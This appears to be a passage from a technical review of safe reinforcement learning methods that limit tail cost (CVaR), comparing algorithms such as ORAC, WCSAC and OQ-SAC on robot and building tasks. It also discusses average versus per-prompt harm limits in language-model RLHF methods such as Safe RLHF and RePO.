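On PointGoal1, these results hardly support the claim of a better trade-off. At α = 0.5, ORAC earned 0.4 points more than WCSAC. If the ± figures are standard deviations across seeds, that is about one standard error, a difference that chance often produces. At α = 0.25, the 0.7-point difference is even smaller relative to its standard error. The tail costs were also nearly the same. But ORAC earned more during training, so it may learn faster even if its final performance is about the same.

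On PointButton1 at α = 0.5, ORAC earned slightly less than WCSAC, but its average CVaR-0.5 of 9.6 was within the limit, while WCSAC's 11.9 exceeded it. The difference in CVaR is suggestive, at about 1.6 standard errors. Not all ten ORAC runs met the limit, since their standard deviation was 3.5 and would have been at most about 2.1 if they had. At α = 0.25, both methods exceeded the limit. McCarthy and colleagues call ORAC's return there "significantly higher", but the difference is less than one standard error.

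ORAC's success on PointButton1 also depends on its settings. McCarthy and colleagues tried seven variations at α = 0.5, changing β_R, β_C or the number of cost critics, with four seeds for most of them. Only the variation with two cost critics kept CVaR-0.5 within 10. The other six averaged between 10.3 and 14.6. ORAC's best navigation result came at α = 0.25 with eight cost critics, where it earned a reward of 12.7 with a CVaR-0.25 of 8.2, while WCSAC earned 6.7 with a CVaR-0.25 of 12.0. But with three critics, ORAC's tail cost was much higher than WCSAC's.

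Limiting CVaR at all and changing how it was estimated each reduced tail cost far more than optimism did. On PointGoal1, switching from SAC-Lagrangian to WCSAC at α = 0.5 cut CVaR-0.5 by about two-thirds and return by only 4 per cent, although SAC-Lagrangian had not met even its limit on mean cost. The WCSAC baseline in these tests estimates CVaR using the minimisation formula with a learned threshold. In a five-seed comparison on PointButton1, this version had a CVaR-0.5 of 13.0, against 25.8 for the original quantile version. In GuardedMaze, the newer version never found the long path, so McCarthy and colleagues used the original.

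None of these tests establishes safety in the worst tenth of episodes. ORAC's best CVaR-0.25 on PointGoal1 is 10.0, which is compatible with a CVaR-0.1 anywhere from 10 to 25.

Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, offer a reason for the small effect. They reimplemented ORAC, whose code was not public, and compared exploration methods on several navigation tasks. An agent with no optimistic exploration did about as well as one with ORAC's. Early in training, the cost critics underestimated cost because violations are rare and the critics had been trained on few of them. Optimism about cost can't correct that error and may add to it. The overestimates that McCarthy and colleagues suspect in the maze may not be the main problem in navigation.

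### Keeping a building warm through power cuts

The strongest evidence for a better trade-off comes from CityLearn, a simulator of energy use in buildings. The agent earns more reward by drawing less electricity from the grid, and incurs cost when the indoor temperature leaves a comfort band. Random power cuts affect about a tenth of time steps and can last for hours. The agent cannot prevent them but can prepare by charging a battery. Each episode covers a month in 720 steps, the budget is 720 and α is 0.05. McCarthy and colleagues again used ten seeds.

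| Method | Return | Mean cost | CVaR-0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | −606 ± 8 | 773 ± 15 | 861 ± 27 |
| WCSAC | −1,418 ± 119 | 623 ± 39 | 700 ± 39 |
| ORAC | −1,299 ± 57 | 630 ± 18 | 703 ± 26 |

ORAC's return was 118 points higher than WCSAC's, a gap of nearly three standard errors, at almost the same tail cost. Both methods met the limit on average. This test is the only one of the three that combines a strict risk level with a full comparison of return and tail cost. ORAC also did better during power cuts, with temperature violations in 65% of the affected steps, compared with 70% for WCSAC.

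WCSAC's caution left its return 812 points below SAC-Lagrangian's, and ORAC recovered only about 15 per cent of that difference. Some of the loss was unavoidable, because SAC-Lagrangian exceeded the budget even on average, but the experiment does not show how much.

### The cost of exploring

ORAC's lower bound deliberately assigns uncertain actions a lower cost than the critics' average prediction. When the true cost is high, the agent learns this by incurring it. McCarthy and colleagues acknowledge that ORAC aims for a safe final policy and does not guarantee safe exploration. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) notes that overestimating cost discourages exploration, but that underestimating it in high-cost regions can draw the agent repeatedly into unsafe states.

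Li and colleagues counted these failures in a driving simulator. They trained each method once in each of three traffic scenarios, then tested it in 2,000 episodes per scenario. Their version of ORAC used the same type of critics as their own method, COX-Q. The table shows totals across the three scenarios.

| Method | Unsafe events in training | Collisions in 6,000 tests | Tests that ran out of time |
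|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 5,290 | 282 | 2 |
| ORAC | 10,641 | 143 | 985 |
| COX-Q | 4,582 | 132 | 5 |

ORAC had about twice as many crashes and road departures as SAC-Lagrangian during training, but half as many collisions afterwards. It also failed to reach the goal in time in 985 tests, 887 of them in an overtaking task. Optimistic exploration evidently does not always prevent a passive final policy. Each scenario had only one training run, so these figures could change considerably with another seed.

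COX-Q keeps the optimistic shift but restricts it. Where the predicted cost is over the limit, it removes any part of the shift that would increase cost or reduce reward. It also shortens the shift to keep predicted mean cost within the limit. If the predicted cost is 8, the limit is 10 and the full shift would add 4, COX-Q makes half the shift. In running tasks with a speed limit, both kinds of optimism raised the cost incurred during training, but COX-Q kept it within the cost limit. These safeguards depend on the cost critic, so they gave little protection early in navigation training, when the critic underestimated cost.

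Optimism may also be unnecessary on running tasks. Tetteh and Fleming adapted ORAC into a controller called OQ-SAC, which stayed tail-safe on two such tasks even without the shift in action, as the next section describes.

### Pessimism in the policy update

Mani, Pequignot and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPO*, start from the opposite concern, that an agent does too much damage while learning. Their method, sharpness-aware policy optimisation, leaves the choice of action alone and makes the policy update more pessimistic. It works with algorithms such as TRPO-Lagrangian, which collect data with the same policy that they train. Each update has three steps:

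1. Find a slightly different policy, within a small KL divergence of the current one, that is predicted to perform worst on reward minus λ times cost.
2. Work out which change to the network would most improve that worse policy.
3. Apply this change to the current policy.

Mani and colleagues interpret the worse policy as a plausible bad case, given how little data the agent has. In a simplified model with normally distributed actions, they show that the method responds more strongly to rare bad actions and less strongly to rare good ones. With a KL limit of 0.005, their formula strengthens the response to a bad action three standard deviations from the average by about 30 per cent, and weakens the response to an equally unusual good action by about 24 per cent. Actions one standard deviation away are almost unaffected. In the experiments, a much smaller limit of 0.0001 most often worked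 best, and at that limit the formula changes these responses to rare actions by only about 4 per cent. The simplified model may therefore not explain the whole effect.

A "bad" action here is one with a low combined score. It may be dangerous, or it may just earn little reward, and the update treats both the same way.

In their main experiments, Mani and colleagues added SHAPO to four existing methods, including CPO and Sauté RL, and tested them on PointGoal1, PointButton1 and two walking tasks in which each fall counts as a violation. They used five seeds and measured return against the cost accumulated over training. They report that SHAPO improved return, safety or both in every case. On PointGoal1, Sauté RL already had the lowest training cost, and SHAPO reduced it further without lowering return. SHAPO also improved a Lagrangian method at every starting value of the multiplier they tried,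 so its benefit did not come only from penalising cost more heavily. They tuned SHAPO's two extra settings for these tasks but kept the original methods' settings fixed, which may have favoured SHAPO somewhat. Adding SHAPO increased training time on PointGoal1 from 85 to 100 minutes.

Mani and colleagues also report fewer high-cost episodes, based on the 95th percentile of episodic cost for the four-legged Ant and the 80th for Walker2d. On these tasks a fall ends the episode, so an episode's cost is either 0 or 1. A lower percentile therefore means that the robot fell less often, not that its worst episodes became less severe. SHAPO also leaves the underlying constraint unchanged, so CPO or a Lagrangian method with SHAPO added still limits only mean cost. A designer who needs a tail-safe policy must still measure CVaR separately.

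## Where tail cost has been brought within budget

Tetteh and Fleming measured tail cost directly at a strict risk level, comparing the CVaR-0.1 of each trained policy over 100 episodes with the usual budget of 25. Several methods stayed within the budget and still earned a high return on running tasks, but none did on navigation tasks. Other researchers report much better navigation results after longer training and at milder risk levels, so the training set-up may explain part of the failure.

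### Five standard algorithms in navigation

The first experiment covered algorithms that limit only mean cost. The table averages each result over the available training runs.

| Task | Method | Runs | Return | Mean cost | CVaR-0.1 | CVaR-0.1 ÷ budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 4.6 |
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 4.4 |
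| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 5.4 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 9.2 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 5.6 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 | 14.0 |
| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 1 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 | 18.2 |
| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 | 9.8 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 | 14.1 |

Tail costs ranged from 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. The paper's title, *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, describes only CPO, because every other method in this table also exceeded the budget on average. CPO hardly did the task, and its tail cost was higher than that of three methods with almost nine times its reward.

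Those three methods behaved much like an agent with no constraint, since unconstrained PPO had almost the same return and mean cost in the benchmark results of Ji and colleagues. The table is therefore good evidence that standard algorithms often fail in navigation, but none of its policies keeps mean cost within the limit, does the task well and still has a dangerously high tail cost.

### Stricter constraints in navigation

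To find out whether a stronger constraint would help, Tetteh and Fleming collected 38 training runs with one seed each, 29 on PointGoal1 and nine on PointButton1. The runs used four families of method:

- **Feasibility gating (13 runs).** A critic predicts whether a violation lies ahead. Its training target is the larger of the current violation, 0 or 1, and the discounted prediction for the next state. Some versions put a multiplier on this prediction. Others follow RESPO in pursuing reward only where the critic predicts safety.
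- **Budget as state (4 runs).** These follow Sauté RL, with different budgets and penalties.
- **Tail-driven multiplier (12 runs).** This is SAC-Lagrangian with a multiplier that responds to the ten most recent training episodes, through either their CVaR-0.1 or their mean cost plus a multiple of the standard deviation.
- **Quantile-CVaR critic (9 runs).** A critic predicts 32 quantiles of future cost for each state and action. The policy update penalises the average of the highest ones, and the multiplier follows the CVaR-0.1 of recorded episodes.

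None of the 17 PointGoal1 policies in the standard 100-episode evaluation was tail-safe, including the one trained without a constraint. As the penalty on cost grew, return fell towards zero, but CVaR-0.1 stayed above about 130 and often rose. Among the methods with a multiplier, only settings with λ close to zero kept a high return, and their mean costs were far over budget. On PointButton1, where only the last two families were tested, return stayed near zero at every setting and CVaR-0.1 was between 200 and 420.

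Unlike the passive agents described earlier, which met their limits by avoiding the task, these agents earned almost no reward and still incurred high costs. The hazard zones on PointGoal1 do not move, so a robot that starts outside them and stands still incurs no cost. A tail-safe policy therefore exists, but training did not find it, so the experiment does not establish how much return an agent must give up to meet a tail limit on PointGoal1.

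Details of the four families may have contributed. Deep inside a hazard zone, the feasibility critic's target is 1 whatever the robot does next, so the robot has little reason to leave, whereas the original RESPO minimises the total future cost in such states. In the budget-as-state runs, the penalty does not grow as the agent goes further over budget. In the tail-driven runs, the CVaR-0.1 of ten episodes is the highest episode cost, which makes the multiplier very noisy.

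Tetteh and Fleming suggest another reason, that the robot must pass through hazardous places to do the task, so penalizing cost also discourages progress. This could explain why the budget-as-state method did so much worse here than in Sauté RL's own navigation test, where the robot had plenty of room to drive around a single fixed zone. They did not test this explanation separately.

Two other recent methods are designed to get more information from the few costly episodes. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fits a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model of values beyond a high threshold, to the most extreme costs. It limits an extreme quantile of cost and reuses extreme samples more often in training. *SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the costs of recent episodes still match a safe reference distribution, which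 avoids fitting the tail. When they do not match, it switches from improving reward to reducing cost. It made violations rarer and milder during training, with competitive returns, which is useful when training itself can do damage. However, a final policy may still have a CVaR above the budget.

### Running tasks

Tetteh and Fleming then tested optimistic quantile-CVaR SAC (OQ-SAC), which they adapted from ORAC. It has three reward critics and three cost critics, and each cost critic predicts 16 quantiles. The policy update penalises the average of the four highest quantiles, which corresponds to α = 0.25. During data collection, OQ-SAC shifts each sampled action slightly in the direction that most improves an optimistic score. A quarter of each critic training batch comes from the tenth of stored steps with the highest cost.

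Unlike ORAC, OQ-SAC uses a fixed multiplier, which the researchers choose for each task. The budget of 25 is therefore used only to judge the result, not in training. Researchers must again choose a weight by hand, which constrained methods are meant to avoid. Tetteh and Fleming fixed the multiplier after an adaptive one proved unstable in a single run on Ant. The return reached 2,715 during that run, but the final policy's return was −628.

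Most methods in the table below trained for a million steps with three seeds. OQ-SAC trained for half as many steps on HalfCheetah and used five seeds on Walker2d. Each cell gives the return, then CVaR-0.1. Bold marks methods that were tail-safe on every seed.

| Task | OQ-SAC | SAC-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian | WCSAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,868; **0** | 3,255; 597 | 3,146; 581 | 2,756; **0** |
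| Hopper | 877; **1.0** | 1,164; 97 | 517; 18 | 1,016; 180 |
| Ant | 2,656; **0.9** | 2,909; **6.1** | 171; 15 | −683; **4.5** |
| Walker2d | 1,617; 10.7 | 1,273; **6.8** | 551; 54 | 481; 34 |

OQ-SAC was tail-safe on every seed in three of the four tasks. On the fourth, Walker2d, one seed of five narrowly exceeded the budget, with a tail cost of 28.3. On HalfCheetah, OQ-SAC earned only 12 per cent less reward than SAC-Lagrangian, whose cost in the worst tenth of episodes averaged almost 24 times the budget. But SAC-Lagrangian was tail-safe on Ant and Walker2d, and on Ant it earned more reward than OQ-SAC.

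OQ-SAC kept tail cost within budget by removing nearly all cost, rather than trimming the tail of a distribution with a moderate mean. Its mean costs on the four tasks were 0, 0.1, 0.9 and 2.4. When the mean is at most a tenth of the budget of 25, CVaR-0.1 cannot exceed the budget, whatever the shape of the distribution. A running robot can keep its cost this low by staying below its speed limit, which still allows a substantial return.

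Limiting only the mean cost can also bring the tail cost within budget. In the HalfCheetah results of Ji and colleagues, PPO-Lagrangian had a mean cost of zero, so its CVaR-0.1 was also zero. In *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, four methods that limit only the mean earned rewards above 5,100 on the Humanoid running task at mean costs of at most 0.3, so their CVaR-0.1 averaged at most 3. WCSAC, which limits the tail, earned 2,995 on the same task at a mean cost of 7.2. However, the Humanoid task may be an easy test of safety, because in a version run by Li and colleagues, none of the baseline methods learned to move fast enough to reach the speed limit.

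The WCSAC results in the table come from a re-test with the older Gaussian critic. Tetteh and Fleming set α to 0.1 and used a fixed multiplier of 5 on all four tasks, whereas OQ-SAC's multiplier was chosen for each task. The comparison may therefore favour OQ-SAC. The negative return on Ant is not typical of WCSAC, whose quantile version earned over 2,800 on that task in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*.

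### Which parts of the method mattered

OQ-SAC combines optimistic exploration with a penalty on CVaR. Tetteh and Fleming removed each in turn on HalfCheetah and Hopper, the two tasks where SAC-Lagrangian had the worst tail costs. They also trained ordinary Lagrangian methods with average-cost budgets of 25, 10 and 5, then tested the policies against the original tail limit of 25. For each Lagrangian method, the table shows the policy with the highest return among those that met that limit.

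| Method | HalfCheetah: return | Hopper: return |
|---|---|---|
| OQ-SAC | 2,868 | 877 |
| OQ-SAC, penalty on mean cost | 2,948 | 1,246 |
| OQ-SAC, no optimistic shift | 2,908 | 1,162 |
| SAC-Lagrangian, lower budget, one seed | 1,693 (budget 10) | 1,000 (budget 5) |
| PPO-Lagrangian, lower budget, one seed | None tail-safe | 1,319 (budget 5) |

Both reduced versions of OQ-SAC were tail-safe on every seed, so neither optimism nor the CVaR penalty was necessary on these tasks. The reduced versions also had higher average returns on Hopper, but the differences were less than one standard error. On HalfCheetah they trained for twice as long as the full method, so the returns are not comparable.

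Tetteh and Fleming tested only mild optimism. OQ-SAC shifts actions by 3 per cent of their maximum size, while ORAC starts with a shift of four standard deviations. They also never removed optimism and the CVaR penalty together. Every version kept the hand-picked multiplier and the extra training on high-cost steps, so either of those could be responsible for the low tail cost.

The runs with lower average budgets suggest that a designer may not need a special method to control tail cost in running tasks. An average budget of 5 guarantees only that CVaR-0.1 is at most 50, but on Hopper it kept CVaR-0.1 within 25 for both Lagrangian methods. Either their costs were less concentrated in the worst episodes than the guarantee allows, or their mean costs were well below 5.

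Lowering the budget was less attractive on HalfCheetah. SAC-Lagrangian earned 41 per cent less reward than OQ-SAC, and PPO-Lagrangian was not tail-safe at any of the three budgets. With one seed per setting, the runs show that a lower budget can work, but not how often it does. Tetteh and Fleming did not test it on navigation tasks, where the need is greater.

A designer who lowers the average budget should check the new budget against recorded costs, because a small error in a critic can remove the protection. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* proves that if a critic's quantiles have a root-mean-square error of δ and its estimate of mean cost is m, CVaR-0.1 may be as high as 10(m + δ). If δ is 1, m must be at most 1.5 to guarantee a CVaR-0.1 of at most 25. If the designer uses the same critic to estimate CVaR-0.1 directly, an estimate of up to about 21.8 gives the same guarantee.

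### A tail that holds nearly all the cost

OQ-SAC failed on all four navigation tasks, as did the two Lagrangian methods.

| Task | OQ-SAC: return | Mean cost | CVaR-0.1 | SAC-Lagrangian: return | Mean cost | CVaR-0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal2 | 4.6 | 58 | 358 | −0.2 | 55 | 475 |
| PointButton1 | 1.2 | 99 | 397 | −2.6 | 45 | 245 |
| CarButton1 | −0.7 | 88 | 468 | −0.3 | 49 | 331 |
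| PointPush1 | −0.1 | 20 | 204 | 0.0 | 8 | 76 |

PPO-Lagrangian had the highest return on every task, but that return never exceeded 7.0. It also had a lower tail cost than OQ-SAC on every task except PointPush1. Its CVaR-0.1 was still at least 242, so none of the three methods offered a usable compromise between return and tail cost.

PointPush1 is the clearest case of a mean cost within budget alongside a high tail cost. OQ-SAC's mean cost there is 20, but its CVaR-0.1 is 204, more than eight times the budget. The CVaR is 10.2 times the mean, which exceeds the mathematical maximum of 10 only because the figures are rounded. If both are rounded correctly, the unrounded mean is between about 20.35 and 20.5, and the worst tenth of episodes contributes at least 20.35 of it. The other nine-tenths therefore had an average cost of at most about 0.17.

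This trained policy behaves like the 90/10 policy, with almost all of its cost in one out of ten episodes. SAC-Lagrangian came close to this pattern, with a mean cost of 8 and a CVaR-0.1 of 76.

Tetteh and Fleming also plotted how cost built up during 40 episodes from one OQ-SAC policy per task. In the highest-cost navigation episodes, violations continued for much of the episode. A brief crossing of a hazard zone would produce a single short rise in cost, so these robots probably stayed in hazards or kept returning to them.

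### Is navigation harder, or just less well learned?

Tetteh and Fleming propose that tail cost can be controlled when a policy often produces episodes that are both safe and rewarding. They ran individual OQ-SAC policies for 200 episodes each. Every episode on HalfCheetah and 99.5 per cent of those on Walker2d stayed within budget, with median returns above 2,900 on both. On PointGoal2, the safe episodes earned almost no return. On PointButton1, some safe episodes earned a high return, but only 7 per cent of episodes were safe.

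This pattern follows partly from the definition of CVaR, because a policy can pass the test only if at least 91 of its 100 episodes are within budget. If its average return is also high, most of those episodes will normally have high returns.

The tail-cost requirement is often stricter in practice. A theorem in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* implies that if costs in the worst tenth of episodes fall off exponentially, a tail-safe policy exceeds the budget in at most about 3.7 per cent of episodes. Counting the episodes that are both safe and rewarding is therefore a useful way to describe success, but it does not explain why training produces so few of them in navigation.

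A test on PointGoal1 with different numbers of hazard zones gives the proposal mixed support. Each row comes from one OQ-SAC policy, trained with the same seed and a multiplier of 0.06.

| Hazard zones | Return | Episodes within budget | Return in those episodes | CVaR-0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 28.0 | 40.9 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | −0.4 | 116.2 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 27.4 | 82.3 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 27.7 | 176.9 |
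| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 4.9 | 397.2 |

Tail cost depends on how costly the unsafe episodes are as well as how many there are. With one zone, safe episodes were common and rewarding, but the policy was not tail-safe because the ten episodes over budget made up the entire worst tenth, with an average cost of 40.9. With two zones, 94 per cent of episodes were safe, but the other 6 per cent must have had an average cost of at least 177.

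Apart from the two-zone run, tail cost rose with the number of hazards, as expected if crowded floors make control harder. But each setting was run with one seed, so the two-zone result and parts of the trend could be due to chance. The multiplier also stayed at 0.06 throughout. A somewhat heavier penalty might have brought the one-zone policy's tail cost within budget with little loss of return, but nobody has reported trying it.

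Tetteh and Fleming also compare the cost distributions of two policies. One SAC-Lagrangian policy on HalfCheetah produced separate groups of low-cost and very high-cost episodes, with costs above 250 in 85 of 200 episodes. A policy on PointButton1 had more evenly spread costs, with only six episodes above 250. A clear gap between low-cost and high-cost behaviour might make it easier for training to select the low-cost behaviour. But one policy per task is too little evidence to establish this, and the tasks differ in many other ways.

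Tail cost was controlled in all of the running tasks and none of the navigation tasks. Running robots face a fixed speed limit, while navigating robots face a new layout in each episode. Hoang and colleagues judge the running tasks easier because they have no obstacles or random elements, and because a high score does not depend on speed alone. The experiment cannot separate the effects of these differences.

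Evidence from outside the study suggests that navigation itself is not the obstacle. In its test with one fixed hazard zone, Sauté RL kept tail cost far below the budget and lost little return. That task was much simpler than PointGoal1, but it also required steering around a hazard. Training the same robot on fixed and random layouts with equal numbers of hazards would test this more directly.

The early underestimation of cost that Li and colleagues found in navigation could instead explain the poor results. They also measured how often actions that would raise reward conflicted with those that would lower cost. In the first 200,000 steps, conflicts arose less than 10 per cent of the time, and on PointPush1 less than 2 per cent. If conflicts are really that rare, hazards seldom force a choice between progress and safety, contrary to what Tetteh and Fleming suggest. However, the method checks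 for conflict only where predicted cost is over the limit, so a critic that underestimates cost would also make conflicts look rare.

In the same experiments, COX-Q brought average cost below a limit of 10 on PointGoal2, CarButton1 and PointPush1, with ten seeds per task. An average of 10 still allows a CVaR-0.1 of up to 100. But the critic's error shrank towards zero during training, so the length of training is an obvious possible cause of the failures above.

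### Better results on PointGoal1

Two earlier studies obtained much lower tail costs on PointGoal1. The table compares Tetteh and Fleming's stricter constraints with the quantile version of WCSAC tested by Yang and colleagues and with McCarthy and colleagues' strictest ORAC setting.

| | Stricter constraints | Quantile WCSAC | ORAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 1 million | 4.5 million | 5 million |
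| Seeds | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Strictest risk level in training | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Steps per episode | 1,000 | 1,000 | 400 |
| Budget | 25 | 25 | 10 |
| Simulator | Safety-Gymnasium | Safety Gym | Safety-Gymnasium, longer time steps |
| Return | Near 0 under strong penalties | 9.2 | 32.8 |
| CVaR-0.1 ÷ budget | Above about 5 | 0.9 to 1.5 | 1.0 to 1.8 |

The two ranges in the last row are calculated, because neither study measured CVaR-0.1. WCSAC's range was worked out earlier from its mean and CVaR-0.5. ORAC's cost averaged 10.0 in the worst quarter of episodes and 7.2 in the worst half, so by the same reasoning its average in the worst tenth is between 10 and about 18.

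Even at the top of these ranges, tail costs were far closer to the budget than in the later study. ORAC's result also shows that tail cost can fall without return collapsing first. In the same experiment, SAC-Lagrangian's CVaR-0.1 was between 3.1 and 4.8 times the budget, similar to the 4.6 times that Tetteh and Fleming measured for the same algorithm. Limiting CVaR-0.25 brought the tail down to at most 1.8 times the budget with ORAC and about 2.1 times with WCSAC, at a loss of 7 to 9 per cent of return.

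These studies still do not prove that any method has met the stricter standard, because a CVaR-0.1 in the upper part of either range would be over budget. The quantile version of WCSAC also had less than a third of the return of unconstrained SAC, so only ORAC and the newer version of WCSAC combined a low tail cost with a high return.

Longer training probably helped, since cost critics improve with data, but it cannot be the whole explanation. The SAC-Lagrangian agents of McCarthy and colleagues still exceeded their limit on mean cost by 55 per cent after 5 million steps. The milder risk levels also made the task easier, because more policies meet the constraint and critics have more data on the worst quarter of outcomes than on the worst tenth. But OQ-SAC was also trained at a risk level of 0.25, and its CVaR-0.1 was seven times the budget with eight hazard zones, possibly because its fixed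 multiplier was too low.

The shorter episodes may have mattered too, even though the budget per step was the same. With γ = 0.99, a critic's estimate depends mostly on roughly the next 100 steps, which is a quarter of a 400-step episode but only a tenth of a 1,000-step one. The longer time steps also allow the estimate to include more distant hazards.

The way a method estimates CVaR also affects whether it meets its limit. When McCarthy and colleagues re-ran the quantile version of WCSAC on their PointGoal1 task, it earned a return of 34.9, but its CVaR-0.5 was 14.3 against the limit of 10. The version based on the minimisation formula earned 33.9 with a CVaR-0.5 of 9.0. In the experiments of Yang and colleagues, the quantile version was instead too cautious, meeting its limit but giving up most of its return.

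Even studies that use the same task name and budget report different results. In *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, SAC-Lagrangian had a return of 15.0 on PointGoal1 at a mean cost of 20.0, while Tetteh and Fleming measured a return of 25.4 and a mean cost of 48. WCSAC had a mean cost of 3.2 in the first study, so its CVaR-0.1 was at most 32, but its return was only 5.5. One paper describes a cost that grows with the robot's depth inside a hazard zone, and the other describes a cost of 1 for every step inside. If both descriptions are accurate, the same trajectory would receive different costs in the two studies.

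No experiment has varied these conditions one at a time. Running the four families of stricter constraint for 5 million steps on the standard task would separate the effect of training length from that of the other conditions. McCarthy and colleagues could calculate the tail cost of their policies without new training, because they already ran 100 evaluation episodes per seed, and CVaR-0.1 is the average cost of the ten most costly episodes.

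## Average and per-prompt safety limits in language model training

Developers who want a language model to be helpful without causing harm also have to choose between average and worst-case limits. The model is the policy, the user's prompt is the state, and the whole answer is the action, so an episode is usually a single answer. Most researchers limit the average harm of the answers, so a model can meet the limit and still give harmful answers to some prompts.

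### Helpfulness as reward and harm as cost

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is trained to score well on the reward model. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) separated helpfulness from harmlessness, which people had usually judged together. Crowdworkers ranked answers separately for each and labelled every answer safe or unsafe. Dai and colleagues trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harm rankings and labels. The cost model gives harmful answers a positive score and harmless ones a negative score.

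Their stated goal was a cost of at most zero for every answer to every prompt. Because this is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, they limited the average instead:

maximise E[R(x, y)], subject to E[C(x, y)] ≤ d.

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer that the model samples, R and C are the two learned scores, and d is the budget. Training uses the Lagrangian method and adjusts λ according to a moving average of recent costs.

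Dai and colleagues applied this method three times to Alpaca-7B, a small chat model. Before the second and third rounds, they searched for prompts that still drew harmful answers and added them to the training data. The share of answers that crowdworkers flagged as harmful fell from 53.1 to 2.5 per cent, and human ratings of helpfulness also rose. The method also balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than any of seven fixed weights on cost.

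Many later methods keep the average limit. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) also limits expected cost, and *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the approach to models that handle images. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and balances reward against cost as the model generates each answer. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes the average limit as the standard one.

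### How harmless answers offset a harmful one

Suppose two models each answer three prompts, and the budget is zero.

| Prompt | Cost, model A | Cost, model B |
|---|---|---|
| A request for a recipe | −12 | −1 |
| A question about a quarrel with a neighbour | −9 | −1 |
| A request for help making a weapon | 15 | −1 |
| Mean cost | −2 | −1 |
| Mean of max(cost, 0) | 5 | 0 |

Both models meet the average limit, although model A helps with the weapon. Its harmless answers to the first two prompts offset the harmful one. Because the mean is below the budget, training lowers λ and puts more weight on helpfulness for all three prompts. Lowering the budget to −1.5 would be worse, since it would exclude model B and still permit model A.

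Because these costs can be negative, a limit on their mean does not restrict the tail the way it did in the robot tasks. Sufficiently negative scores on other answers can keep the mean within the limit, however harmful one answer is.

### Penalising each unsafe answer

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this offsetting "safety compensation". Their method, RePO, returns to the original goal of a cost of at most zero for every answer. It maximises:

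E[R(x, y)] − λE[max(C(x, y), 0)],

with a further penalty for moving too far from the starting model. An answer with a cost of −12 now counts as zero, so it can't make up for an answer with a cost of 15.

In each batch, RePO updates the model on harmless answers using reward alone, and on harmful answers using reward minus λ times cost. The weight λ grows with the average of max(C, 0) and never falls, but it has an upper limit. A high enough reward could therefore still outweigh the penalty for a harmful answer, as with the finite penalty in Sauté RL.

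Peng and colleagues first tested a model whose mean cost was already below zero, even though nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Training with a limit on average cost did not make it safer, but RePO reduced the number of unsafe answers.

Their main experiments trained Alpaca-7B and Llama3.2-3B on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate judgements of helpfulness and harm. The comparison included SACPO, which also limits average cost but learns directly from people's preferences, without reinforcement learning. The table shows the reward and cost models' scores for answers to held-out prompts from the same dataset. GPT-4 judged answers to a different set of prompts.

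| Starting model | Training | Change in mean reward | Mean cost | Cost at most zero | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | – | 6.2 | 44% | 24% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.5 | 91% | 51% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −0.19 | −8.3 | 81% | 60% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | +1.01 | −13.9 | 96% | 72% |
| Llama3.2-3B | None | – | 7.5 | 42% | 22% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.9 | 77% | 46% |
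| Llama3.2-3B | SACPO | +2.90 | 4.1 | 54% | 25% |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | +0.16 | −12.4 | 91% | 69% |

When Llama3.2-3B was trained with Safe RLHF, the mean cost was well below zero because negative costs offset the positive costs of 23 per cent of answers. RePO cut that share to 9 per cent and achieved a higher reward. Since the RePO model was trained to meet a stricter limit, Safe RLHF probably missed better policies in training.

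RePO also had a lower mean cost than Safe RLHF on both models, so some of its advantage may come from penalising harm more heavily overall. A Safe RLHF model with the same mean cost as RePO would be a fairer comparison. The results include the share of unsafe answers but not how harmful the worst ones were.

Helpfulness did not collapse under RePO, although a λ that could only rise had often made robots passive. One likely reason is that a language model can nearly always give a harmless answer, and RePO still trains the model to make those answers as helpful as possible.

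### More confidence in the mean

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different weakness of Safe RLHF, which is that a model may meet the average cost limit on its training prompts by luck. Its method, HC-RLHF, trains under a stricter constraint, requiring mean cost plus a multiple of the standard deviation to stay within the limit. It then tests the model on held-out prompts and accepts it only if an upper confidence bound on mean cost is within the limit. Otherwise, it returns no model.

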